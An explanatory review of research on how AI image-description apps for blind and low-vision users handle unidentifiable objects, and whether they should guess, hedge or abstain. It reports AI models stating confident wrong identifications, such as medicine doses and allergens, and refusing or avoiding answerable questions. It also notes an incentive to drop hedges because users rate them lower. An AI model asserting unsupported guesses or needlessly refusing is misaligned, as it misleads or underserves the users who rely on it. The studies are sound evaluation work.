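# When an AI image description should guess at something it cannot identify

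## What it means for an AI to guess at part of a picture

In AI image description, an AI writes text about what a picture shows. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people use it to identify food packages, toiletries and other things around the house, often through a phone app that speaks the text aloud. Most current apps use a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 86 BLV people who already used such tools. About three-quarters used them at least weekly to identify products.

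Many pictures contain an unidentifiable element, a part that the describer (a person or a model) cannot name with confidence from what the picture shows. Suppose a blind person takes a jar from a kitchen shelf, photographs it and asks what it is. The photo shows a jar with something red inside, and the label is a blur. The person might hear any of these:

- "This is a jar of pasta sauce." This is a flat assertion, which names the element as fact with no sign of doubt.
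- "This is a jar of something red, possibly pasta sauce." This is a hedged guess, which gives the likeliest identity and marks it as uncertain.
- "This is a jar with red contents." This is a broad description, safer because it claims less.
- "I can't tell what is in this jar, because the label is too blurry to read." This is an abstention.

The flat assertion and the hedged guess may rest on exactly the same evidence. Only the hedge lets the listener know that.

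Real answers often mix the four. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), Huh, Xu and colleagues collected answers to 600 photo questions from expert human describers and six VLMs. The experts and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, often put a tentative guess and an admission of failure in the same answer. The jar is one of their examples. The answer includes both a guess that the color "suggests it might be a jar of pasta sauce" and an admission that the text is not legible enough to identify the exact product.

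### Judging an answer about the jar

If the jar holds salsa, "pasta sauce" fails on correctness, which is whether the description matches the picture. It may still do well on plausibility, which is how likely the description seems to be right to someone who cannot check it. Huh and colleagues had to separate the two when they asked people to rate answers. Sighted raters who could see the photo scored correctness, and everyone else scored plausibility.

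Specificity is how much a description commits to. "Pasta sauce" is more specific than "a tomato product," which is more specific than "something red." Suppose the describer assigns a 60% chance that a jar contains pasta sauce, 25% that it contains salsa and 15% that it contains jam. "A tomato product" then has an 85% chance of being right, and "something red" has close to a 100% chance. A broader description is always at least as likely to be true as a narrower one, because it covers every case the narrower one covers. But it can easily be less useful, for instance to someone about to pour the jar over spaghetti.

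Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are right. If an app attached "60% sure" to a hundred guesses and about sixty turned out right, those guesses would be well calibrated. A single guess about one jar can't show whether the app is well calibrated, and guesses marked "possibly" can't be checked for calibration until someone decides what percentage the word stands for.

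### VizWiz, a record of real photos and questions

Much of the evidence on unclear photos comes from VizWiz, which began as a phone app in May 2011. A blind user took a photo, recorded a question about it and waited for an answer. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, turned the app's records into a public dataset for visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures. They started with 48,169 questions that users had agreed to share and kept 31,173 after removing those that were unusable or might expose someone's identity. The most common question was "What is this?"

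Ten crowd workers then gave new answers to each question. They were told to write "Unsuitable Image" if the photo was too poor to answer from (all white, all black, too blurry) and "Unanswerable" if the photo did not contain the answer. Gurari and colleagues counted a question as not answerable when at least half of its ten answers were one of these two labels, which was the case for 28.63% of questions. This is different from the 28% figure in the same work, which is the share of images that at least two workers labeled "Unsuitable Image."

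An "unanswerable" label is a majority verdict among people working quickly, and it is less certain than it sounds. Of the 600 questions that Huh and colleagues sampled from VizWiz, 230 carried the label. Expert describers, who spent nearly four minutes on each question, answered 99 of those 230. Often a few of the original workers had also offered an answer but were outvoted. The experts may also have been guessing, so the count does not prove that the 99 photos contained the information. They also failed to answer 61 of the 370 questions that the crowd had found answerable, in cases where they did not know the particular object.

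### Why the describer cannot tell

A poor photo is the obvious reason an AI might fail to identify something in a picture. For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) had five crowd workers check each of 39,181 VizWiz images, and counted a flaw when at least two workers reported it. Blur affected 41.0% of the images and bad framing 55.6%. In 14.8%, the flaws were so severe that the workers could not recognize the content. Obstructions and bad lighting were rarer but more serious. A little over 40% of the images with those flaws were unrecognizable, compared with 8.3% of images that merely needed rotating.

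Newer photos may fail in other ways. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), a diary study of an AI description app, 92% of 316 photos were clear, but 64% had poor lighting. Better phone cameras could explain some of the change, though the two projects also labeled photos differently. If blur or darkness hides the jar's label, the AI should name the flaw and ask for another picture.

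A sharp photo of a jar does not help someone read the label if the label faces the wall. Chiu and colleagues found that only 30.2% of the unanswerable VizWiz questions came with an unrecognizable image. In the rest, people could make out the picture, but it did not show what the asker wanted to know. The describer should then ask the person to turn the jar around or move the camera, because a steadier shot from the same angle would fail again. But about 41% of the questions attached to unrecognizable images were answerable, so a photo too poor to caption may still be good enough for a narrow question.

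Sometimes a photo shows enough to identify an object, but the model still fails to identify it. Garg and colleagues show photos BLV people took of a can of soup, a box of cake mix and other products that sighted people can recognize despite blur, rotation or bad framing. None of the four VLMs they tried (Molmo 72B, Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1) identified the products both completely and correctly. In such cases, a different describer, such as a sighted volunteer, could identify the product.

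Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, makes the same distinction in the wording of the reply. He recommends "I don't think it's possible to tell" when the picture lacks the answer, and "I can't judge" when someone else might be able to tell. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a model that cannot read a label has no obvious way of knowing that a person could. Davis also covers questions with a false premise. If the person asks what flavor of jam this is and the jar plainly contains pickles, the describer should correct the mistake first.

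Finally, a question about a picture may have no single right answer. In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) asked crowd workers to explain why people had given different answers to 44,955 picture questions. Ambiguity played a part in 81.3% of cases. Synonyms and differing levels of detail ("plane" against "Boeing") each played a part in roughly 70%. Asked "What is this?" about a jar on a crowded shelf, one person will answer "a jar," another "pasta sauce" and a third "a pantry," and all three can be right. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest changing the question when it is ambiguous, and retaking the picture when it is poor or lacks the answer. A new photo would not help with the jar, but an app that can hold a conversation could ask what the person wants to know.

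### How a model comes to name what the photo does not show

*NoLan* (2026) describes a VLM as generally having two main parts: a vision encoder, which converts the image into numbers, and a language decoder, which produces the text. The decoder writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the image's numbers, the question and the words already written, then usually picks one of the most likely. Training also makes some words more probable after "a jar of," whatever the image shows. Researchers call this tendency the prior. When the label is blurred, the image contributes little to the choice, and "pasta sauce" can be the most probable continuation because red food in a jar is often pasta sauce. The procedure doesn't require the picture to support the word, and the sentence is equally fluent whether or not it does.

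Guessing can produce a hallucination, a detail the model states that the picture does not support. The *NoLan* experiments separately tested the vision encoder of the model LLaVA-1.5 in cases where the model hallucinated about objects. The encoder's output still showed with high accuracy whether the object was there, so the model had the visual evidence in those cases but its text did not reflect it.

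*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) measured how much prior expectations affect the answers of eleven open models. It used pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Blurring the picture shifted answers toward the expected word, and so did a stronger prior. Both effects held in ten of the eleven models, and the effect of clarity also appeared in three frontier models. Together, though, clarity and prior strength explained only 3 to 10% of the variation in outcomes, so they describe a tendency but cannot predict what a model will answer about a particular jar. The jar is also a slightly different case, because its blurred label gives no evidence for or against "pasta sauce", while the study's pictures contradict the expected answer.

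*When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examines errors in attributes such as color, state and material. The visual signal predicted these errors much better than the strength of the language prior did. A classifier that used only the language prior's strength identified hallucinations with about 59% accuracy, barely above the 57.9% from always picking the more common outcome. If an app calls brown contents red, a weak or misleading visual signal is therefore a more likely cause than language habits.

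The prior also makes a good guess possible. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that suppressing the prior when an image is ambiguous can remove a useful inference. A sighted friend who squints at the jar and suggests pasta sauce relies on much the same kind of expectation.

### From keyword lists to conversation

Designers had to choose among these responses well before today's VLMs. In April 2016, Facebook introduced automatic alt text, which described photos for people using screen readers, software that reads aloud what is on a screen (Facebook, 2016). Facebook limited the system to about 100 concepts and required a precision of at least 0.8, meaning the software was right at least 80% of the time when it reported a concept. The output was a list, such as "Image may contain: two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor." The engineers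 had considered software that writes whole sentences but judged it not yet accurate enough.

The team had also tried attaching a confidence level to each item. Schiller and Farivar (2017), in *Accessibility Research*, report that the team dropped the idea after interviewing blind users, and that a wrong item often seemed worse than a missing one. For the jar, such a system might have produced "Image may contain: food," or nothing. Leaving something out is different from abstaining, because the listener never learns there was a label to ask about.

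*Rich Image Captioning in the Wild* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that wrote captions in full sentences. A model trained on 2,500 captions that people had rated for quality gave each caption a confidence score. When the score fell below 0.25, the system replaced the caption with a broad description, "this image is about" followed by the concept it had detected most strongly. On 1,380 Instagram pictures, the system raised the share of captions that judges rated good or excellent from 31.5% to 47.9%.

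*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues) describes how Microsoft's CaptionBot put its confidence score into words, with openings such as "I'm not really sure but I think it's…" or "I'm 98% sure that's…". The guess that followed was just as specific when the caption expressed doubt. For a photo of Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage, the caption used in the study gave a disclaimer and then described a man doing a skateboard trick at night.

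Today's apps mostly return free text and let the person ask more. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 77% of respondents used Be My AI, more than any other accessibility tool. According to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, it sends the photo to OpenAI for processing, then gives the user a description and options for following up. In such a system, whether the app makes an assertion about the jar, hedges or abstains depends largely on the words the model happens to generate, whereas Facebook's engineers had set a cut-off to decide this.

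*AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave long answers that lacked the specific information the user wanted. Garg and colleagues note that most platforms do little to help people understand errors, which they could do by giving a confidence figure or several likely descriptions. Anders Søgaard, a professor of natural language processing in Copenhagen, warns in sciencenews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* about systems that sound certain while they are guessing.

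Some tools now try to get a better picture before they describe it. Google's Guided Vision, which began rolling out in the Gemini Live app on October 1, 2026, can prompt the user to pan right, tilt down or step back (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*). With the jar, that could replace a guess with a reading of the label, if the problem was the camera's aim and the model can read the label once it is in view.

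## What blind and low-vision readers want when the AI cannot tell

Sometimes the reader can't get a more informative picture, for example when the photo comes from a stranger's post or the label on the jar has worn away. The AI then has to choose between a detailed description that may be wrong, such as "pasta sauce," and a more reliable but less detailed one, such as "a jar with red contents."

### More information or more reliable information

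In 2017, MacLeod and colleagues asked six blind Twitter users about this trade-off. Each participant went through 14 tweets with images that Microsoft's software had captioned. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers told participants beforehand that an algorithm had written the captions, that some would be wrong, and that each caption's opening words showed how confident the software was. Afterward they revealed some of the errors and asked whether participants would rather have more information that was sometimes wrong or less information that was more reliable.

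The study quotes three participants, who disagreed about whether captions should risk errors to give more information. One man accepted some risk because he expected the captions to be fairly accurate most of the time. A woman preferred less information if it was correct, because she would then feel more confident about retweeting. The third, a 24-year-old software developer, had trusted the captions until he heard what some of the pictures really showed. He said such inaccurate captions did not give him confidence, but he still chose more information, adding, "I can make that decision whether I want to trust it or not."

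His answer only works if readers can tell which captions to doubt, and the same interviews suggest they sometimes can't. The caption about a man doing a skateboard trick accompanied a Hillary Clinton tweet saying that some people "may say our best days are behind us." The woman who wanted less but correct information decided that the skateboarder must be an older man, which would fit the tweet. A New York Times tweet asking why Italy isn't kinder to gays had a caption describing a person holding a tennis racquet, though the picture showed two copies of the statue of David, one with his arm around the other. One participant supposed that the person was a tennis player who might be gay. Another expected the linked article to explain the racquet. He accepted that it might be a badminton racquet or a beach ball, but he didn't suspect a bigger mistake than that.

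Both captions opened with an admission that the software was not confident. The hedge did not stop people from explaining the mistake away.

The woman with the skateboarder theory was also less careful than she said she was. She said she trusted the captions only 50% and had her daughter check a photo before she retweeted it. But she also said she probably would have just retweeted the Clinton tweet as a picture of a skateboarder. Her friends would then have asked why she was posting about politics.

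She was only predicting her own behavior, and she did so in a lab. MacLeod and colleagues caution that people may act differently at home. Six interviews are too few to show how common the pattern is, although the team also found fairly high trust in a later experiment on caption wording with 100 BLV people. The invented stories are better evidence than her prediction, because participants came up with them while thinking aloud, after the warning and before anyone told them which captions were wrong. These stories suggest that some people who ask for more detail overestimate how well they will filter it.

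### The cost of saying less

Readers can also make up stories about a description that is too vague. For *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* (2020), Stangl, Morris and Gurari interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people about images they encounter online. The title comes from a participant's complaint about Facebook's image descriptions, which sometimes listed only "person, shoes, and trees." She asked whether the person was naked, or was wearing only shoes and standing on top of a tree. Facebook's engineers designed the system to omit anything it could not recognize reliably, and every word in that list may have been correct, but she still had to work out the scene herself.

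A broad description may also repeat what people already know. *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* (2018) quotes a woman with low vision who got the description "dog" for a photo she had taken of a dog. She already knew it showed a dog, and wanted to know which way the dog was looking and whether its tongue was out. Other participants struggled to tell similar photos apart because the software described them identically. Likewise, someone who has just taken the jar off the shelf can feel that it is a jar, so "a jar with red contents" adds only the color.

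*Beyond Alt Text* (2025), a blog post from the American Foundation for the Blind, calls a vague list such as "outdoor, dog, person, grass" almost useless in practice, but better than no description for someone browsing a website. It treats a confident error as worse than either, such as a caption about people smiling at a party on a picture of three people in suits at a funeral. The post is one author's argument and reports no survey. Its ranking is plausible for pictures that a reader comes across by chance, but less obviously right for a photo that the reader took to get an answer.

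According to *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), users who get no specific feedback tend to blame themselves when the model fails. One participant summed it up as "garbage in, garbage out." So an app that says only "I can't tell" may leave someone retaking a photo that was never the problem. It is much more useful for the app to give a reason and ask for another picture. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a diary study of 11 blind people using Be My AI, the needed information was often missing from the photo or unreadable, especially on packaging. Sending more photos resolved 66% of those cases. But one participant tried many angles and distances with bottles, asked the AI how to improve the picture, and never got a clear one.

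Some people ask for a guess outright. Another participant in that study wrote, "If you were to guess, how deep is the snow?" The app tended to avoid estimating distances and measurements, even when a user had said a guess would do. The usual objection to guessing is weak here, because the user already knows the number is uncertain.

### What detail and doubt do to trust

In a preliminary survey by Huh and colleagues, eight BLV people preferred long answers from expert describers to short answers from VizWiz crowd workers in 75% of comparisons. They also rated the long answers more helpful (2.65 against 1.93 on a three-point scale). Short answers did better when the question was about a single attribute, such as the color of a T-shirt. The survey can't isolate the effect of detail, because the expert describers were also more skilled and spent far more time on their answers.

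In the main study, 20 BLV and 20 sighted raters judged long-form answers that GPT-4V, Google's Gemini and the expert describers had given to VizWiz questions. Each rater first ranked the three answers to each of 12 questions, then rated 36 answers on a three-point scale for qualities such as relevance, helpfulness and plausibility. The researchers ran the test with and without the image. In the version with the image, BLV raters got a brief text description of the photo instead.

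All groups ranked the experts and GPT-4V above Gemini, often because their answers contained more information. But the errors in Gemini's answers were hard to notice without the photo. BLV raters gave all three sources high plausibility scores, averaging 0.84 out of 1, while sighted raters who could see the photos scored Gemini well below the others for correctness and said its answers contained wrong information.

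In follow-up interviews, blind and low-vision raters said that extensive detail made an answer seem more correct and expressions of uncertainty made it seem less correct. GPT-4V and the experts often expressed uncertainty because the photo was poor. Gemini did so less often, and the raters trusted its answers even though they were brief.

If the app is 60% sure about the pasta sauce, its hedge should make the listener trust that answer less than one the app has read off a clear label. But when people compare two describers with the same evidence, the one that says "possibly pasta sauce" will seem less reliable than the one that says "pasta sauce," so a company that watches user ratings has a reason to drop the "possibly."

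Blind and low-vision raters preferred Gemini's short answers on relevance, because GPT-4V would describe a shirt's surroundings when asked the shirt's color. They also found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about blurry photos repetitive, except where the blur explained why it could not answer. A describer that has read the label can therefore skip the comment about blur.

Huh and colleagues found that sighted raters who cannot see the photo are a poor substitute for BLV raters. BLV raters tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted raters did, and extra details less relevant. The study did not test why. One possible reason is that sighted people can imagine a blurry photo and notice when an answer claims more than such a photo could show. Of the 20 BLV raters, 16 had been blind or had low vision since birth, and would have had little or no experience of judging photos this way.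 Their experience of listening to long descriptions for one useful fact may also explain why they found extra details less relevant. If these differences hold generally, a panel of sighted people would underestimate how often readers believe a wrong guess and overestimate how much extra description they want.

### Two weeks with an AI assistant

The raters in that study were judging answers about other people's photos, and nothing depended on the result. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) looked at people using AI for their own purposes. The researchers built an app, VisionPal, on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 20 blind and low-vision people each used it for two weeks in late 2024. Participants took a photo, got a one-sentence description, could ask follow-up questions, and then rated the interaction. The researchers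 collected 551 diary entries and checked the answers against the photos.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average satisfaction | 4.13 out of 5 |
| Average trust | 3.76 out of 5 |
| First descriptions with no hallucination | 91.8% |
| Answerable follow-up questions: fully correct | 56.6% (311 of 549) |
| Answerable follow-up questions: some or all of the answer false | 22.2% (122 of 549) |
| Answerable follow-up questions: app abstained | 10.8% (59 of 549) |

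People rated each interaction as a whole, and the first description was usually right, so their ratings don't show that they trusted the false answers. Trust also seems to depend on how good the descriptions are. In the same team's earlier diary study, which used an older and much less accurate captioning model, average satisfaction was only 2.76 out of 5.

But an error can lower people's trust only if they discover it. Low trust ratings typically came from participants who had checked the answer right away, by acting on it or asking someone. One person asked whether there was blue mold on some cheese, and the app said there was none, but a friend standing nearby could see it. Other errors were harder to catch, such as the app misreading a 200 mg medicine label as 100 mg, or the reverse.

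One participant gradually stopped cross-checking the app's answers after a run of accurate ones. That is reasonable for first descriptions, which were right more than nine times in ten, but much riskier for questions about text and graphics, where 34.6% of the answers contained something false. The app declined to answer some of these questions, mostly because the model treated the content as sensitive. When the text was unreadable, the app still tried to answer and sounded confident.

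Many participants wanted neutral, factual language. One objected to the phrase "warm setting" as "manipulative," although she also said she would "rather have more information than not." Another wanted the app, which made only definite claims, to say when it wasn't sure and to call its answer "probably" right. A third found that the app would not describe emotion, gender or eye color, and asked for "at least best-effort estimates with caveats." In a diary entry, one participant complained that the app did not guess at a breed. All of these participants were experienced users of such apps, so beginners may want something else.

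Participants' follow-up questions also showed what they wanted. When VisionPal gave a broad category, they often asked for a more specific one. For instance, after hearing "an anime character figurine from *Demon Slayer*," a participant might ask which character it was. This suggests that an app could start with the broad description and guess at specifics only when asked. But asking takes effort, and one participant, who rarely started a conversation, compared getting all the information to "pulling teeth." The specific answers were also much less reliable than the first descriptions, and the app did not make the difference clear. Only 57.9% of answers to identification questions were correct.

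Not every BLV reader wants an AI to state its uncertainty. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* (2024) had mixed opinions. Some thought that stating uncertainty was critical, especially in apps like Be My AI, whose humanlike tone might encourage too much trust, but one said it did not seem personally relevant. In the interviews by MacLeod and colleagues, one man called the confidence levels the least useful part of the captions because, he said, everyone knows that an algorithm wrote them. He was also the man who expected the article to explain the tennis racquet, so knowing that software makes mistakes did not help him recognize that one.

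### How the task changes the preference

Readers' different purposes help explain much of the disagreement. If a description mentions a skateboarder who isn't there, someone scrolling through a feed loses almost nothing, but the mistake becomes embarrassing if they repost the picture with a comment. The participant who asked for less but more reliable information gave retweeting as her reason. She might well have accepted a guess about a picture she didn't plan to share.

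The reader's purpose also determines which details are worth a guess. The people Stangl and colleagues interviewed wanted descriptions of news images to explain why the picture was there. On social media they wanted to know about expressions and actions, and one said that if a friend was showing off her engagement ring, "a ring" would not be enough without the cut of the stone. In online shops, people asked about color, sleeve length, and scratches or dents on used goods. The interviews did not ask how much risk of error people would accept, but they show that a broad description can leave out the detail the reader needs most. "A shirt" does not help someone choose between a blue shirt and a green one, but a wrong guess at the color could mean returning the shirt.

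People say they are more cautious about health. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* said, "If it's medicine, I am not going to trust the AI 100%," and would double-check. In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) found the same division when they interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people about using generative AI for things they once asked other people to do. Participants accepted AI for low-stakes tasks such as drafting an email, but preferred a human for financial, medical and navigation matters, even if that meant asking for help.

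Having to ask for help is a burden, and participants valued AI partly because it let them make fewer requests of family and friends. The retweeter's daughter had begun to answer requests to check a photo with a long "mooooommmmm." Each time an app declines to guess, the user may have to ask another favor or go without the answer. But a relative who is unsure about a label can say so and look again, while an AI may give a wrong reading in the same tone as a right one.

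Dey and colleagues argue that users can keep AI for low-stakes tasks only if they know in advance which tasks those are. Identifying a jar of sauce is usually low-stakes, but not for someone with a serious allergy to an ingredient. The user knows about the allergy, but the app probably has no record of it. Dey and colleagues suggest a more cautious mode that states more uncertainty, which could be turned on by the user or triggered by context. This would help, but it would still depend on someone recognizing the danger.

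People do sometimes ask AI high-stakes questions. VisionPal users asked it to identify medications, confirm dosages and check whether food was safe, although the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on its answers alone. They may have double-checked the answers, as the participant with the medicine said they would, but the diary entries don't show whether they did. These users were also different people from those who told interviewers they preferred a human.

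What the reader already knows can matter more than the stakes. In *Say It My Way*, a participant who asked for the expiration date on a bag of salad got "February 2024" and knew the salad couldn't be that old. Others accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they could not easily check. Dey and colleagues similarly note that background knowledge makes errors easier to catch, but people often turn to AI because they lack it.

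A wrong guess can still help if the reader has another way to explore. One VisionPal user asked about the order of the buttons above his airplane seat. The answer was inaccurate, but it helped him begin to make sense of the panel. A similarly inaccurate answer about the dials on a gas stove could be dangerous. "Possibly pasta sauce" is useful to a person who plans to open the jar and smell the contents. But someone buying the jar for another person can't open it to check, so they may bring home the wrong product.

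### A comparison that is still missing

None of these studies gave BLV readers a guess and a vague description of the same unidentifiable element and asked which they preferred. A limited search found no study that did, though one may exist. For now, the evidence for either response is indirect.

Two studies come close to testing whether blind and low-vision (BLV) readers want the AI to guess. In *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024), 12 BLV people compared pairs of descriptions of the same image and marked their preference on a five-point scale. The descriptions differed in whether they took account of the surrounding web page, not in whether they guessed. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) used nine image-prompt pairs that were deliberately ambiguous, for reasons such as poor image quality. A new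 experiment could ask participants to compare paired descriptions of ambiguous images like these. To be convincing, it would also have to give them a task, such as picking the right jar for a recipe, and record what happened when the guess was wrong.

Preference ratings alone would probably favor guessing. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people evaluate an AI's replies to general-knowledge questions. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with wrong answers, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. When a system refused some questions, participants did not rate its other answers as more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

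The experiment used text questions that the researchers had chosen, was not aimed at BLV people, and compared definite answers with refusals, some of which gave a reason. It therefore provides little evidence on how readers would compare "possibly pasta sauce" with "a jar with red contents." It does suggest that satisfaction is the wrong thing to optimize. The BLV studies support the narrower conclusion that some readers ask for hedged guesses and many find vague descriptions frustrating. We do not know how many would choose the guess about the jar, or how many of those would forget the "possibly" by the time they started cooking.

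## How often models guess at unclear photos, and how to measure it

The most useful recent figures come from Garg and colleagues, who selected 1,859 photos from VizWiz, each showing one household product that their team could identify with confidence. Of these, 1,130 had a flaw, usually blur, bad framing or rotation, and 729 had none. Four models described every photo, and the researchers checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand. A description counted as correct only if it gave the type of product, the brand and the variety, with no serious mistake.

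| Model | Clean photos (729) | One flaw (460) | Several flaws (670) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 48.3% | 27.8% |

GPT-4.1, the best of the four models, got 75% of the flawed photos right overall. It failed on 284 flawed photos and 11 clean ones. The human standard was demanding because the researchers sometimes looked a product up online before naming it, which a volunteer on a phone call might not do.

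The effect of a flaw depends on the model. Among 55 photos whose only problem was rotation, GPT-4.1 got 49 right and Molmo got 19. An app built on Molmo might get many more right by rotating the photo and trying again.

### Wrong names and missing details

A failed description might name the wrong product or only leave something out. Garg and colleagues give examples of both but no separate counts, so the 25% failure rate does not measure how often GPT-4.1 names the wrong thing.

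Some of the wrong names were far off. When shown a blurred can of light red kidney beans, Gemini described sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama tomato soup and Molmo turkey chili. Only GPT-4.1 got it right. Other mistakes were small but specific. A package of ground beef was 90% lean, but GPT-4.1 and Molmo called it 93% lean and Gemini called it 96%.

One photo of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, was blurred and sideways, and cut off part of the "M." GPT-4.1 and Gemini named the medicine but left out "maximum strength," while Llama and Molmo read the name as "Aucinex." With a second photo that showed the whole name, three of the four models got everything right.

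The scoring counted cautious descriptions as errors. GPT-4.1 described a can of Manwich sloppy joe sauce as a "metal can of what appears to be a tomato-based product" and added that the brand and variety were not fully visible. Gemini called the same can Campbell's condensed tomato soup. Both descriptions counted as incorrect, although the first was true and the second could lead someone to cook with the wrong product. The researchers had also told the models not to mention blur or partly visible objects, and to avoid vague adjectives. Those instructions suit a test of recognition, but they leave little room to express uncertainty.

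Some of the correct answers were probably guesses too. One photo showed only part of a detergent package, with "Tid" and "DS" in view, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini correctly completed this as Tide Pods. Another showed part of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, with the word "zero" visible but not the brand. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper, and the other three models called it Pepsi. A listener could not have told from the wording which answers were right.

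In the survey, respondents rated how often they met various errors, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Missing critical information had the highest rating, at 3.82, and completely made-up descriptions had the lowest, at 2.66. The ratings probably understate how often descriptions name the wrong thing, because a wrong name is harder to notice than a missing detail. Someone who hears "beans" can tell that the kind of bean is missing, but hearing "peaches" gives them no reason to suspect pears. One respondent's app mistook canned pears for peaches, which her husband is very allergic to. More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

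### When the answer is not in the picture

Garg and colleagues excluded any photo in which they could not identify the product, so their results are little evidence of what a model does when nobody can read the label.

Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested this with video in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*. They first surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, who often said they struggled to check whether an AI's information was correct. The team then tested twelve open models (13, according to sciencenews.dk) on five kinds of task. For one task, they wrote 882 questions about 98 videos that blind and low-vision people had filmed. A third of the questions, 294, asked about something the video did not show, and the expected reply was that there was not enough information.

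Seven of the models could handle video, and they scored between 7.7% and 17.7% on these 294 questions. That is equivalent to about 23 to 52 fully correct replies, though the actual counts may differ because the language model that graded the replies could give partial credit. When a question asked what was written on a parcel and the video did not show it, one answer was "Amazon." On questions about the color, shape or number of visible objects, the same models scored between 56% and 78%.

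The researchers then told the models to reply "Not enough information" when the video was insufficient. Every model improved on the unanswerable questions, but most still scored 50% or less. MiniCPM-V 2.6 and Phi-3.5-Vision improved much more, but they also began refusing questions that were answerable from the video.

The scores may make the models look somewhat worse than they were. The guidelines for question writers suggested forms such as "Is there an X in the image?" and counted only "not enough information" as correct. But if a video shows a whole table with no mug on it, "no" is a good answer to "Is there a mug on the table?" The same guidelines give "No" as the right answer to a question about whether there are mangoes next to a toy. The parcel question does not have this problem, because the text can't be read anywhere in the video.

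Søgaard, who worked on the study, told sciencenews.dk that models give their most confident answers to the hardest questions. The published scores measure only whether a reply was right, so they cannot confirm this claim about confidence. They do show that the models usually answered when they should have declined.

A model can also decline to answer a question it could have answered. In one of the study's examples, a model correctly gave the title of a book as "dog years" when asked in English, but when asked in Greek about the same photo, it replied that the question could not be answered. A team that tests only in English would miss this kind of error.

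### Counting refusals

Too few refusals and too many are separate faults, so a test needs a number for each. The abstention tests by Huh and colleagues are a good worked example, although the models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4V declined 47% of their 600 VizWiz questions, or about 282. The published rates allow a reconstruction of the rest, give or take a few questions:

| | Labeled unanswerable | Labeled answerable | Total |
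| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V declined | 189 | 93 | 282 |
| GPT-4V answered | 41 | 277 | 318 |
| Total | 230 | 370 | 600 |

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, here 189 out of 230, or 82%. Abstention precision is the share of the model's refusals that were justified, here 189 out of 282, or about 67% (the published figure is 66% because the counts are rounded). Low recall means the model often answers when the photo does not contain the answer, while low precision means people often hear "I can't tell" about a photo that was good enough.

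A model can score well on recall or precision alone and still handle unclear photos badly. One that declined every question would have 100% recall, and one that declined only the blackest photo would have 100% precision. Accuracy is misleading too, because a model that never declined would be right about answerability for 370 of the 600 questions, or 62%. Google's Gemini scored 66%, but it declined only about 42 questions, including about 32 of the 230 that were unanswerable.

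Huh and colleagues then added an instruction to decline unanswerable questions. Gemini's recall rose from 14% to 51%, which means about 117 justified refusals instead of 32. Its needless refusals also rose, from about 10 to about 63, which could be acceptable if wrong answers are harmful. GPT-4V was already declining often, and the same instruction added about 13 justified refusals and about 41 needless ones, which could make it tiresome to use.

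Precision also depends on the share of unanswerable questions in the test, which was 38% in this sample. Suppose that only 10% of the questions people send to an app are unanswerable, and that GPT-4V still declines 82% of those and 25% of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, it would decline 82 unanswerable ones and 225 answerable ones. Precision would fall from 66% to 27%, although the model's behavior had not changed. A team should therefore also report the share of answerable questions that its system declines, which is 25% in both cases.

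### When the right answer is in dispute

All of these figures assume that the crowd's labels are right, but the expert describers answered 99 of the 230 questions labeled "unanswerable". Measured against those labels, the experts' abstention recall was only 57%, well below GPT-4V's 82%, and their precision was about the same. It would be odd to conclude that GPT-4V was better than experienced describers at judging when to abstain, but nobody can check the experts' answers because VizWiz has no record of what the photographed items really were.

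A second problem is that the score misses guesses in replies that also admit failure. A GPT-4 classifier labeled each sentence of a reply by its function, and the researchers counted the reply as a refusal if at least one sentence admitted failure. The classifier matched human annotators nearly as well as they matched each other. But the reply that suggested pasta sauce and then admitted that the text was not legible counts only as a refusal.

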